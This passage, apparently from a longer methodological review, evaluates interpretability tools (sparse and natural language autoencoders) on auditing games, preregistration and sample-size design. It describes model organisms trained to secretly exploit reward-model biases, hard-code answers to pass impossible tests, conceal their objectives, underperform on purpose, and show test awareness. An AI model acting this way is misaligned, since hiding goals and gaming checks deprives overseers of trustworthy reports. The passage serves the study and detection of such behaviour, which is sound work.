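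The experiments by Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues don't support their claim that improved SAEs, including their own, have answered the earlier objections to SAE probing. The experiments compare SAE latents with a few individual coordinates of the raw activation, whereas the linear probes that beat SAEs in earlier studies used all the coordinates at once.

### What practical tasks can show

A downstream task avoids some of these problems because success at it means something outside the benchmark. Interpretability research commonly uses four kinds of downstream task, and each supports a different claim.

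| Task | What success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a known concept | The tool makes the concept easy to read from the activations | Whether the model uses that information |
| Steering | The direction changes the model's output | Whether prompting would do the job better |
| Finding a hidden flaw in a model organism | The tool helps someone who doesn't know what to look for | Whether natural flaws resemble planted ones |
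| Predicting behaviour | The explanation holds for new inputs | Whether reading the prompt would predict it just as well |

SAEs had mostly lost on the first two. Finding a hidden flaw is closer to what alignment researchers want, because if a model deceives its developers, they won't have a label for the deception.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a model organism with a secret flaw, and other teams try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran a blind auditing game in 2025. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective.

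*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), which later reused the same model, describes how it was given its flaw. The model was a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that secretly tried to please its reward model, the program that scores answers during training. Its makers first trained it on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as favouring chocolate in recipes and disfavouring advice to see a doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so. An investigator had to find the motive behind the odd behaviour, not just notice that the model favoured chocolate in recipes.

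Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that success in the earlier work depended heavily on access to the training data. An investigator who can search the data may find the invented documents, but a real flaw may leave no such document. Four teams are also too few to show which tools were responsible for the success, and nobody who has learned the answer can take part again.

A group led by Bricken therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start fresh each time. The agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model organism, but they failed with one whose training data lacked the invented documents. The successful SAE may thus have worked mainly as an elaborate way to search the training data.

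Sheshadri and colleagues extended the approach from one flawed model to 56. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russian interests or a habit of inventing citations. They planted each behaviour in two ways and trained the model not to confess in two ways, which gave four models per behaviour. An AI agent (Claude Haiku 4.5) investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. The baseline was an ordinary chat interface, and every other set of tools added something to it.

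With chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. With the best tool, it did so in 58.0%. That tool used a second language model to write many varied openings of plain text, which the suspect model continued without the usual chat formatting. Two other tools that also automatically generated many prompts reached 53.2% and 51.6%. Without the automatic prompts, none of the three techniques did better than chat.

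SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. They did help in one case, with a model biased against regulating AI. The agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, which had pointed it toward governance and regulation, but it found the bias in 15 of 16 with either of two automatic prompting tools. The 8 of 16 may also overstate the SAE's benefit, because this model was among the 12 on which Sheshadri and colleagues had developed their tools.

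The agent sometimes had the right evidence and failed to use it, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One model, for example, cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. The SAE showed latents for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. A tool can therefore look good when a researcher inspects its output and still not help an investigation. A low score may also reflect the agent's limits, and a stronger agent might get more out of the SAE.

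Some tools made the agent less successful. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered models toward honesty, the models often confessed to faults they did not have. The agent followed these false leads instead of asking the questions that would have worked, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

The results also depended on how the team made the model organisms. The best prompting tool found more than 80% of the behaviours planted with descriptive documents. On the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A team that tested only the easier models would have been far too optimistic about the tools. All 56 models may be easier to audit than one whose flaw developed by itself, because narrow training on one behaviour tends to leave visible traces inside the model. Prompting is also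 not always enough. In a different game, by Taylor and colleagues, investigators who could only talk to the models failed to identify those that underperformed on purpose.

### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a tool that did better than SAEs on the original auditing problem. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has the same overall shape as an SAE, but a passage of text takes the place of the list of strengths. One copy of a language model turns an activation x into a written explanation z. A second copy turns the explanation back into an activation, R(z). Training reduces the average error:

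L = ‖x − R(z)‖²

An explanation is good by this measure if the second copy can recover the activation from it. The formula does not require the text to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues kept it readable in two ways. They first trained both copies on another model's guesses at what a language model would be thinking about as it read various texts, and they penalised large departures from the model's earlier style. The NLAs they tested captured 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

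The explanations contain many false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more often right than specific claims, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the explanations for several nearby words. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training even as reconstruction improved. This is one more reason not to judge a tool by its reconstruction score.

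They then tested NLAs on the model organism from the game by Marks and colleagues. An AI agent investigated the model using different combinations of conversation, an NLA, an SAE and a search of the training data. Both the NLA and the SAE were trained only on general data, not on the invented Oxford documents. The win rates in the first row of the table come from Anthropic's research summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

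| Training data the agent could search | Without an NLA | Effect of adding an NLA | Effect of adding an SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Won less than 3% of the time | Won 12 to 15% of the time | No reliable gain |
| Early training text only | Search alone did well | No gain | No reliable gain |
| All training data | Did worse than with early text only | Won more often | No reliable gain |

The first row matters most for alignment, because the data behind a real flaw may be rare or not exist. The NLA raised the win rate at least fourfold, but the agent still failed in more than five out of six attempts. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the NLA's explanations described this as a known bias of reward models. The SAE had latents for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

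In the second row, the simplest tool was enough. The agent searched the early training text for "reward model" or something similar and found the Oxford documents almost at once. When it had all the data, it looked mainly in the later training data, where it expected flaws to begin, and often missed the documents. A better search strategy might have removed much of the NLA's advantage in the third row.

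The SAE and the NLA were given the same kind of training data, but the comparison favoured the NLA in other ways. The NLA began as a copy of the flawed model, so it already contained some knowledge of the Oxford documents. This is legitimate, since an auditor would have the model too, but it gave the NLA an initial advantage. The team also chose a layer where earlier research had found a latent for reward-model bias. The output of an NLA at a later layer did not mention reward models, and an auditor facing an unknown flaw would not know which layer to pick. An AI model graded the agents' reports, using rules that the team had adjusted to give more credit for evidence from inside the flawed model. The team checked these rules against 22 reports that two researchers had graded by hand, then finalised them before grading all the runs.

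NLAs also take much more compute. Training one for an open model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and the NLA then generates about 500 tokens to explain a single activation. The prompting tools from AuditBench require neither step and would be a harder baseline to beat than the SAE.

### Predicting behaviour

Investigators can also test an explanation by working out what else would have to be true if it were correct, and checking that. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's explanations indicated that the model had decided the user was really a Russian speaker, well before it wrote any Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that the training data contained questions translated into English with the answers left in the original language, and when they looked, they found such data. This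 is good evidence for the explanation, because the guess was specific and could easily have been wrong.

The researchers tested another explanation by editing it. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's explanation indicated that the model planned to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit in the explanation with a mouse, converted both versions back to activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. This worked about half the time, producing lines that ended in "mouse" or "house", though some of the results were odd.

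Explanations about a model's beliefs are harder to check because nobody can observe the beliefs. To find out whether Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should make the suspicion stronger or weaker. Explanations mentioned tests more often on real evaluations than in ordinary use, and as often or less often after the team rewrote the test prompts to be more realistic. This supports using an NLA to compare suspicion between tests, but not to measure how strong the suspicion is. On one test, the NLA detected suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it, partly because the team sampled only 50 words from each long answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a linear probe or a follow-up question to the model might also detect the suspicion.

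Reading the prompt is also an important baseline for five further tests, in which an AI model tried to recover facts such as a user's occupation from the NLA's explanations alone. Its results improved as the NLA trained, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five. They therefore use these tests only to compare NLAs with one another.

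### Are sparse autoencoders better at discovery?

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that critics have tested SAEs on the wrong tasks. In detection and steering, the researcher starts with a known concept, such as basketball, and has many good ways to act on it. An SAE should be more useful for finding unknown concepts, for example when a researcher wants to know what makes people click on a headline and has no theory.

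Their main evidence is a study of that question by Movva and colleagues, who trained an SAE on numerical representations of headlines and selected the latents that best predicted engagement. A language model then described each selected latent as a hypothesis, such as that headlines about protests attract more readers. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several alternatives, including asking a language model for ideas and using the same representations without an SAE. Raters also found its hypotheses more helpful. This is a real improvement over sensible baselines, but Movva led the study and also co-led, with Peng, the paper that relies on it, so a replication by outsiders would be valuable.

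Peng and colleagues also explain why discovery can tolerate a flawed dictionary. Suppose a latent for protests misses a third of the headlines about protests. It is a poor detector, but a researcher who reads its description can still get the idea that protests might predict engagement. The researcher can then test that idea by labeling all the headlines directly, so the latent's errors don't affect the result.

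This protects against false discoveries but not against missed ones. If the dictionary has no latent for a concept, the researcher won't think to check that concept. Missing a concept matters less when studying headlines, where any useful idea is a gain, than when searching for one dangerous flaw. Korznikov and colleagues found that most SAE designs recovered mainly the common concepts in their artificial data, so an SAE could miss a hidden motive if it is rare.

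The auditing results are also hard to fit into the argument. An agent looking for a hidden behaviour doesn't know the concept in advance, so its task is discovery in Peng and colleagues' sense, yet SAEs helped little in AuditBench and not reliably in Anthropic's benchmark. So whether a concept is known in advance doesn't fully separate the SAEs' successes from their failures. SAEs may be better at finding patterns in a collection of texts than at finding a hidden behaviour in one model. That would also fit earlier studies in which SAEs exposed faults in datasets, though an ordinary linear probe exposed some of those faults too.

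A fair test of discovery would need hidden answers, including rare patterns, that someone other than the investigator had planted or confirmed. Every method would have the same data, investigator, time and number of guesses. The baselines should include a language model that reads the texts, a keyword search, a linear probe's highest-scoring examples, and a dictionary of random directions. Some of the datasets or models should contain nothing unusual, because a method that always finds something will lead investigators to look for faults that don't exist. The test should check each proposed discovery on fresh data.

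The score should also show what each method finds that the other misses, because success rates alone don't reveal this. Suppose there are 20 planted patterns, and a language model reading the texts finds 12 while an SAE finds 10. If four of the SAE's ten are patterns that the language model missed, a team using both would find 16. If all ten are among the language model's 12, the SAE adds nothing.

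### Can a task distort the research?

Some researchers worry that judging interpretability by tasks will damage it, because a measure tends to become less informative once people make it their target (Goodhart's law). For example, a team that must beat a baseline at finding planted flaws may get better at finding those but not naturally occurring ones, perhaps by exploiting traces that only artificial training leaves.

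*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post about Google DeepMind's decision to judge its work largely by such tasks, makes a related complaint. It argues that a team that tries to keep two scoreboards, one for understanding a model and one for improving a safety metric, will end up keeping only the second, because an improved metric is easier to see than an insight. Interpretability methods take more resources than methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs, yet research on them continues only if they perform better, so the research that continues may not be the research that taught people the most. The post argues that NLAs could fail on both scoreboards, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced an explanation, and the explanation may describe thoughts that the model never had.

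One answer to the concern that researchers will over-optimise for practical tasks is that they can do the same with other metrics. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) researchers spent years without an agreed task, and many optimised reconstruction and sparsity instead. Feature absorption is an example of Goodhart's law in that setting.

Teams can also keep changing the task. Google DeepMind's researchers advise others to look regularly for ways their tasks could mislead them. It is less clear how a team would notice this in time. The best warning is probably a gain that fails to carry over to a test that nobody was optimizing for, as happened when the reshaped SAEs were tested on the 113 datasets, or when tools that worked on AuditBench's easier models stopped working on the harder ones. This only works if the team keeps some tests out of its daily research.

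The complaint about the two scoreboards is partly right, because a team that records only win rates will undervalue an insight that has no use yet. But we can test understanding separately, by making predictions that might fail. The NLA passed such a test when its explanations led Anthropic's researchers to the mismatched training data, without beating any baseline. The risk of false explanations, which the post raises, is a reason to demand more such predictions, since an invented thought should usually lead to a wrong prediction.

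## What should a team fix before it sees the results?

Even after a team picks a sensible task, its remaining choices can greatly change the result. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from social media. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten shares can be right nearly 100% of the time, because few posts get that many. With the same data, a model that predicts the number of shares explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tries both can report only the higher figure.

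Experiments with AI agents involve even more choices. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) tested whether language models' estimates drift toward a number they have just seen, as people's estimates do. Vaccaro ran the experiment in 2,430 versions, varying the model, the prompt, the questions and other details. The estimates drifted strongly toward the number in some versions, not at all in others, and away from it in still others.

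Preregistration can rule out this kind of selection, but evidence from economics and psychology suggests that it achieves little if the plan is vague or nobody checks it.

### Preregistration in machine learning

Preregistered studies are rare in machine learning. The NeurIPS conference hosted workshops on the idea in 2020 and 2021. The 2020 workshop proposal, *The pre-registration experiment*, argued that the field rewards researchers for beating the state of the art, so they leave out negative results and other groups waste time repeating the same work. The proceedings, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, contain 23 papers, none with a title about interpretability tools. Reviewers accepted the workshop papers before the experiments took place, so Hofman and colleagues class them as registered reports. In 2023, Hofman and colleagues still believed that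 declaring a plan in advance was not common practice.

Only a few preregistered interpretability studies are easy to find, and they date from autumn 2026. One of them, *Before the Choice* (2026), tested whether a probe could read from a model's activations what would have happened if the model had chosen the option it was about to reject. On 293 test pairs kept locked under the preregistered plan, the probe scored 0.020, while a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice scored 0.195. The paper reports that its hypothesis failed.

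Other papers show useful ways to write a plan. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) fixed, for each model, the data split, the layers, the method for finding a steering direction, and six predictions with a numerical pass mark for each. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) labels every analysis as preregistered, exploratory, a pilot, or a later addition whose rule for interpretation was set before the result. None of these studies appears to test whether a team should keep relying on its main tool.

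"Preregistered" can also mean less than a reader might assume. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), it means that the researchers saved time-stamped files in their own project folder. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026) used an outside archive. The plan was to wait for all sixty runs before evaluating them, but the software evaluated each run as it finished, so the researchers saw results before they corrected an error in the plan's paperwork and reached a verdict. They disclosed this and reported no change to the scientific protocol. Software can enforce a plan. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), the program that ran the experiment would not start if anyone had altered the committed protocol.

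### A plan for testing an interpretability tool

Hofman and colleagues offer the closest thing to a template. Researchers define the problem, the score and the baselines before they train anything, then describe the finished model before they test it. Six PhD students tried it on a practice problem, predicting depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several needed reminders to commit to one approach instead of listing options. When the students were asked what they would do after a disappointing test score, half described steps that involved going back to the test data.

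The template includes a question about which baselines a researcher will use, but not about how well anyone will tune them. The trial with the students did not include the baseline question.

The plan in the table below is new, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It combines existing templates with precautions against the errors that misled other fields. In the example, an auditing agent uses an SAE to see which latents are active in a model with a hidden flaw.

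| Item | Example entry | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | With the SAE, the agent finds more hidden flaws than with the best alternative at the same cost | Fitting the claim to whatever the data show |
| Task, and why the tool should win it | Finding flaws that nobody has described to the agent. The SAE needs no labels and may reveal concepts the model won't discuss | Choosing a task because the tool won it, or dismissing a lost task as the wrong one |
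| Held-out data | Model organisms whose flaws nobody used while developing any of the methods | Tuning on the test set |
| Baselines | Chat alone, the best automatic prompting tool, and a dictionary of random directions | Omitting the simple method that would have won |
| Tuning | A sceptic tunes the baselines and the team tunes the SAE. Each side gets 50 settings, two weeks and the same practice models | Crediting the tool with the benefits of tuning |
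| Main score | Share of runs in which the agent's report names the planted flaw, under fixed grading rules | Reporting the most flattering of several scores |
| Smallest gain worth having | 15 percentage points over the best baseline | Counting a real but trivial gain as success |
| Number of runs | 16 runs per method on each of 32 model organisms, with no early stopping | Mistaking noise for a gain, or stopping while ahead |
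| Decisions | A staffing change for each possible outcome | Finding reasons to continue whatever happens |

The claim has to match the score, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists a mismatch between the two as one of the field's main faults. The claim in the table is about finding flaws, so a good result would not show that the SAE had found the model's true concepts.

Testing a tool on held-out flaws is better than testing it on held-out models, because a held-out model can still have a flaw the tool was developed on. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their AuditBench tools on 12 models that covered six of the 14 hidden behaviours. The remaining models included other versions of those six, so only eight behaviours were entirely new to the tools.

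A team should compare its tool with the strongest baseline. In AuditBench, a new tool that succeeded in 50% of runs would look much better than chat alone, but the best prompting tool already succeeded more often.

*Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) suggests that a team state in advance the range of settings it will try when tuning or, if that is too restrictive, the procedure for choosing them. The team should also disclose what it tried before writing the plan. Vaccaro's template includes this disclosure because a researcher who tested fifteen prompts may have registered the one that happened to give the expected result.

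Teams often fail to specify the smallest gain that would make their tool worthwhile. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against reporting an effect with no basis for judging whether it justifies the cost. The team should base the minimum gain on what the tool costs to build and run, and set it before anyone has a result to defend.

### How many runs the test needs

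Suppose the agent finds the hidden flaw in 45% of runs with the best baseline, and the tool must raise that to 60% to justify the resources it takes. The team wants at most a 5% chance of declaring a difference, in either direction, if there is none. It also wants 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the true rate with the tool is 60%.

Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives a general formula for comparing two averages. For results that are either success or failure, it becomes

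n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of runs in each arm of the experiment, p₁ is the success rate without the tool and p₂ the rate with it. The value 1.96 corresponds to the 5% two-sided test and 0.84 to the 80% power. The terms in square brackets measure how much individual runs vary. With the team's figures,

n = 7.84 × (0.2475 + 0.24) / 0.0225 ≈ 170

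A slightly different formula in *Statistical primer* gives 173. Smaller gains take far more runs to detect, because the formula divides by the square of the gain. Detecting an improvement from 45% to 55% would take about 390 runs per arm, and from 45% to 50% about 1,560.

### Why one model organism is not enough

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, meaning that one result doesn't help predict the next. Repeated runs on the same model organism break this assumption because they share the same flaw, which may be easy or hard to find. With chat alone, the AuditBench agent identified models that cared too much about animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but identified models that deferred to users who were wrong in only 17 of 64. A team that used all 170 runs on an animal-welfare model would have almost no room to show a gain. With any single organism, the team would learn precisely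 how much the tool helps with that flaw but very little about how much it helps with others.

*Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the standard correction for studies that test whole groups, such as school classes. It multiplies the sample by

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of runs per organism and r is the correlation between runs on the same organism. Suppose r is 0.2, which is only a guess, and the team runs each organism 16 times. The multiplier is 1 + 15 × 0.2 = 4, so each arm needs 680 runs on about 43 organisms. Adding more runs per organism helps less and less. Even with an unlimited number, each arm would need at least 170 × 0.2 = 34 organisms.

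That calculation gives each arm its own organisms. A cheaper design tests both methods on the same organisms and averages the differences, so that an easy flaw helps both methods equally. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Wang showing that such paired comparisons can be several times more powerful. The number of organisms then depends on how much the measured gain varies between them. If its standard deviation is 30 points, the team needs

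7.84 × (30 / 15)² ≈ 32 organisms

The 30-point standard deviation is an assumption, and a team would need a pilot study to estimate it. The organisms also need to have different flaws, because versions of the same flaw are not independent tests. AuditBench, for example, has four versions of each behaviour but only 14 separate flaws. With 14 flaws and the same standard deviation, the smallest gain that a team would have an 80% chance of detecting is about 22 points, roughly the lead that AuditBench's best tool had over chat.

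Ignoring this problem can make results look much more certain than they are. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing language models, cites a finding that the correct standard error can be more than three times the one researchers usually report. An experiment whose standard error is three times what was expected is only as informative as one with a ninth of the runs.

### What each outcome would change

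A significance test alone can't determine what the team should do. Gan distinguishes statistically significant results from results large enough to matter, and recommends looking at the 95% confidence interval, the range of gains that fit the data reasonably well. With 170 independent runs per arm, or the 32 paired organisms, the interval extends about 10.5 points on either side of the measured gain. The team can use that interval and the 15-point threshold to define its four outcomes. The staffing changes in the table are examples.

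| Outcome | Rule | Measured gain | Consequence for staffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear win | The interval is above zero and the measured gain is at least 15 points | 15 or more | Keep everyone on the tool for another year and try it in a real audit |
| Unclear | A gain of 15 points is still possible, but the result is not a clear win | 4.5 to 15 | Hire nobody new, test 32 more organisms once, and treat a second unclear result as a tie |
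| Tie | The interval rules out a gain of 15 points but is not wholly below zero | −10.5 to 4.5 | Move half the staff to the best baseline or to another approach |
| Loss | The interval is wholly below zero | Below −10.5 | Stop developing the tool for this job and move the staff once they have published the result |

Under these rules, a tool that makes no difference would produce a tie about 77% of the time, an unclear result 20% of the time and a clear win less than 1% of the time. A tool that truly reaches 60% would produce a clear win only half the time, because its true gain is exactly at the 15-point threshold and its measured gain is as likely to fall below that as above. More runs would not change this. A tool that truly reaches 65% would produce a clear win about 83% of the time. The 80% power calculated earlier is only the chance of ruling out a gain of zero.

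A stricter team could require the whole interval to be above 15 points. A tool with a true rate of 65% would then need about 1,500 independent runs per arm to have an 80% chance of passing, and few teams could run that many.

A tie counts against an SAE that takes weeks to train if the baseline is a set of prompts, but it would favour a tool that needed fewer resources than the baseline. Whoever controls the team's staffing should sign the plan, because otherwise the last column isn't binding.

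### Letting a sceptic tune the baseline

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a test together and agree beforehand what each result would mean. For an interpretability tool, it is natural for the team to tune its own tool and a sceptic to tune the baselines. This deals with the "designer's curse", because each method has someone who knows it well and wants it to win.

Agreeing on the plan beforehand also lets both sides raise objections while they can still improve the experiment. The objections to AxBench and the detection studies came after the results were known, and the follow-up studies introduced new differences. If both sides have signed the plan, neither can easily say afterwards that the test was unsuitable. If they can't agree on the smallest gain worth having, they can register both figures and let readers see whether the result depends on the choice.

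A sceptic may be as biased as an inventor. A sceptic who knew the hidden flaws could write prompts that happened to reveal them, so neither side should see the test organisms. Each side should also check the other's code for mistakes, as the inventors of the gene models did for Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues. And the sceptic needs a reason to work hard, such as authorship of the paper whatever the result.

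A third party can hold the test organisms and grade the reports. The blind auditing game by Marks and colleagues partly followed this arrangement. Blinding kept the investigators from steering toward a known answer, but the project came from Anthropic's own alignment and interpretability teams. An evaluator from outside the company would have less interest in the result. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns about undisclosed conflicts of interest in which researchers' jobs or funding depend on showing that a method works.

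Outside evaluators have drawbacks too. They need access to a model's activations, which companies may not want to give, and they may use an unfamiliar tool badly. Each side can avoid the second problem by preparing its own method and leaving the evaluators to run the test. If outsiders can't get access, another team in the same company could run the test, as long as that team's budget doesn't depend on the result.

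### Can a team plan exploration?

Much interpretability research starts when somebody looks at a model and notices something odd, which nobody can specify in advance. One student in the trial by Hofman and colleagues worried that preregistration would have ruled out earlier work that had led to insights about transformers. The student then realised that this work had been exploratory, so the preregistration template would not have applied to it.

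A team can explore freely for most of the year and preregister only the tests that will decide its staffing. Vaccaro similarly argues that researchers can report a surprise as a surprise and then confirm it in a preregistered follow-up. She suggests staged plans for work between exploring and testing. For example, a team might register that it will switch to harder organisms if the agent finds more than 90% of the flaws in a pilot. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) describes a looser option for qualitative studies, in which researchers keep updating the plan to record how their thinking changes. That would suit somebody reading through latents, but it would not provide a test.

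Vaccaro argues that preregistration is more necessary when experiments are cheap, because a researcher can try hundreds of versions and nobody else will know. She is replying to Horton and colleagues, who doubt its benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Her argument is convincing for auditing agents, which a team can rerun as often as it likes. However, a dishonest team could run the experiment in secret and then register the version that worked. Disclosure rules depend on honesty, so it is safer if somebody outside the team holds the test organisms.

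### When models change faster than plans

A plan written for one model may be out of date by the time the team has finished. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, use the release of new models to limit p-hacking. The researcher registers the whole procedure and the rules for which future models qualify, then runs it on the first qualifying model that appears. Because that model doesn't exist at the time of registration, nobody can tune the analysis to it.

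Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two questions with known answers. The first asked language models which of two days' food had fewer calories, when neither day was lower on average. Some combinations of prompt and settings made the later day look lower on one model, but 32 of 44 such results disappeared on the next model released. The second asked whether human-written peer reviews came from an AI, and 17 of 23 false results disappeared. In the part of the study that they had preregistered, six of seven false results disappeared.

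In the food task, the false result persisted on the next model 27% of the time, but about 24% of all valid results in that task were false in the same way. A combination that "worked" on one model was therefore hardly more likely than any other to work on the next, which suggests that most of the successes were luck. Fresh data on the old model might also have exposed many of them.

The median wait for a new model was only 10.3 days, but this counted chat models that anyone could use online, from four companies. An interpretability team needs a model whose activations it can read, and it may have to train a new SAE before it can start the test.

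The best settings will probably differ on the new model too, so the plan should fix each side's method and budget for choosing settings, rather than the settings themselves. Zhang and colleagues do this for prompt tuning, treating the tuning procedure and its budget as the thing to evaluate. A team that does the same can run one plan on several generations of models and see whether its tool's advantage lasts.

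## When should a team persist after a loss?

A fair test measures how well a tool works at one moment, and some methods that lost early comparisons have later won. A team whose tool has lost has to judge whether it lost because of the idea itself or because of something that could change, such as the data, the computing power or the details of the method. Two of the best-known comebacks happened in forecasting and image recognition.

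### From M4 to M5

The M competitions test methods of forecasting series of numbers, such as a shop's monthly sales. M4, in 2018, covered 100,000 series. Six entries relied on machine learning alone. *N-BEATS* (2019) reports that the best of them came 23rd out of 60 and the other five came 37th or lower. *The M4 Competition* (2018) reports that none of the six beat a benchmark that averaged a few statistical forecasts, and only one beat a method that repeats the last value with a seasonal adjustment. The winner combined a neural network with exponential smoothing, a statistical method that gives recent values more weight.

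In the 2020 M5 competition, teams forecast 28 days of daily sales at Walmart, and machine learning dominated. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports that the winner, an undergraduate, had an error 22.4% lower than the best of 24 benchmarks. The other four prize-winning teams also used machine learning and beat that benchmark by more than 20%.

The biggest change was in the data. M5's series all came from one company, while M4's were mostly unrelated, so a model in M5 could learn from thousands of similar products at once. Entrants could also use prices, promotions and holidays. This extra information explains part of the gain, since adding some of it to two kinds of statistical benchmark lowered their errors by 6% and 13%. Makridakis and colleagues think the rest probably came from learning across products and from more flexible models.

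The victory was incomplete. Only 415 of 5,507 teams beat the best benchmark, and more than half did worse than repeating the last value. The top 50 teams' average lead over the benchmark was 40% for Walmart's total sales but only 3% for individual products. Most of the leading teams used decision trees, and *Forecasting with trees* (2021) points out that other methods had dominated M4. *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods* (Januschowski, Gasthaus and colleagues, 2022) argues that the division between "machine learning" and "statistical" methods is more tribal than technical. If so, machine learning appeared to lose and then win partly because the label covers many tools.

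Oreshkin and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they kept the data the same and changed only the method. On M4's main score, where lower is better, the best pure machine-learning entry had scored 0.915 and the hybrid winner 0.821. Oreshkin and colleagues' deep networks scored 0.797 in a version with no parts designed for forecasting. M4's answers were public by then, so this was not a blind test, but it suggests that the pure machine-learning entries lost in 2018 because of how people built them.

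The contest is still undecided. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, October 2026) tested TimesFM-3, a large Google network trained on more than a trillion data points, against classical methods on 7,200 artificial time series. Neither won overall. TimesFM-3's error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method on every type of series, while each classical method's error was at least 2.2 times that of the best method on at least one type. On 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition, TimesFM-3 did about as well as the entries that had placed fifth to seventh eight years earlier.

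### Image recognition before 2012

In the 2000s, most computer-vision researchers designed features by hand. They specified the patterns a program should measure, such as edges and colours, and trained a simple classifier on those measurements. Neural networks, which learn their own features, were out of favour. The field's leading conference rejected one paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton tell this story in a prologue they later added to their 2012 paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*.

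That paper describes the network that changed researchers' minds. In the ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, and an error was counted when the right label was not among a program's five guesses. The network's error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the best hand-designed system. The network had used some extra training images, but a version without them had an error rate of 16.4% in ImageNet's official results, so the extra data explain only about one point of the eleven-point gap.

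The network's basic design dated from the 1980s, but data, computing power and method had all changed. Earlier collections of labelled photographs held tens of thousands of images, and this one had 1.2 million. Two graphics processors could train the network in less than a week. The network also used a simpler formula for its neurons, which made a smaller network learn six times as fast, and a technique called dropout, which switches off random neurons during training to prevent overfitting.

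*Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) reports that no deep network entered the ImageNet contest in 2010 or 2011. So neural networks had not lost a fair test on a large set of photographs. Researchers had extrapolated from weak results on small datasets and slow computers. Krizhevsky and colleagues add that many researchers had thought deep networks were too difficult to train, when the networks needed far more labelled data and computation. The field moved quickly once the 2012 result was public, and *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that the vast majority of the 2013 entries used deep networks.

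### Why comeback stories mislead

People tell these stories because they ended well. Suppose 100 methods lose to a baseline, their inventors all persist for ten years, and five of the methods eventually win. Anyone who studies only the five winners will see that all their inventors persisted and may conclude that persistence works, although it failed 95% of the time.

To estimate how often losing methods later succeed, a historian would need a list of them made before the outcomes were known, and such a list is hard to find. The film-rating, metric-learning and fluid-equation cases can't supply the rate either, because they are well known for newer methods that disappointed. Older methods can also recover, as matrix factorisation did when Rendle and colleagues tuned it after it had looked obsolete, so the argument for persistence could equally support continuing to work on the baseline.

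Comebacks show that an early loss does not prove an idea is bad. They also suggest looking for a large change that somebody can identify, since there was one in both cases.

### Progressive and degenerating programmes

In the 1970s, the philosophers Imre Lakatos and Larry Laudan tried to describe how scientists can reasonably stay with an idea that has run into trouble. Both thought that several large frameworks usually compete within a field, as Peter Godfrey-Smith explains in *Lecture 14* (2020).

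Lakatos judged whole research programmes instead of single theories. A programme has a hard core of assumptions that its members protect, and a belt of others that they adjust when a prediction fails. For SAEs, the core might be that a model's concepts are directions that a sparse dictionary can recover. The belt would include assumptions about the training data, the sparsity penalty and the size of the dictionary.

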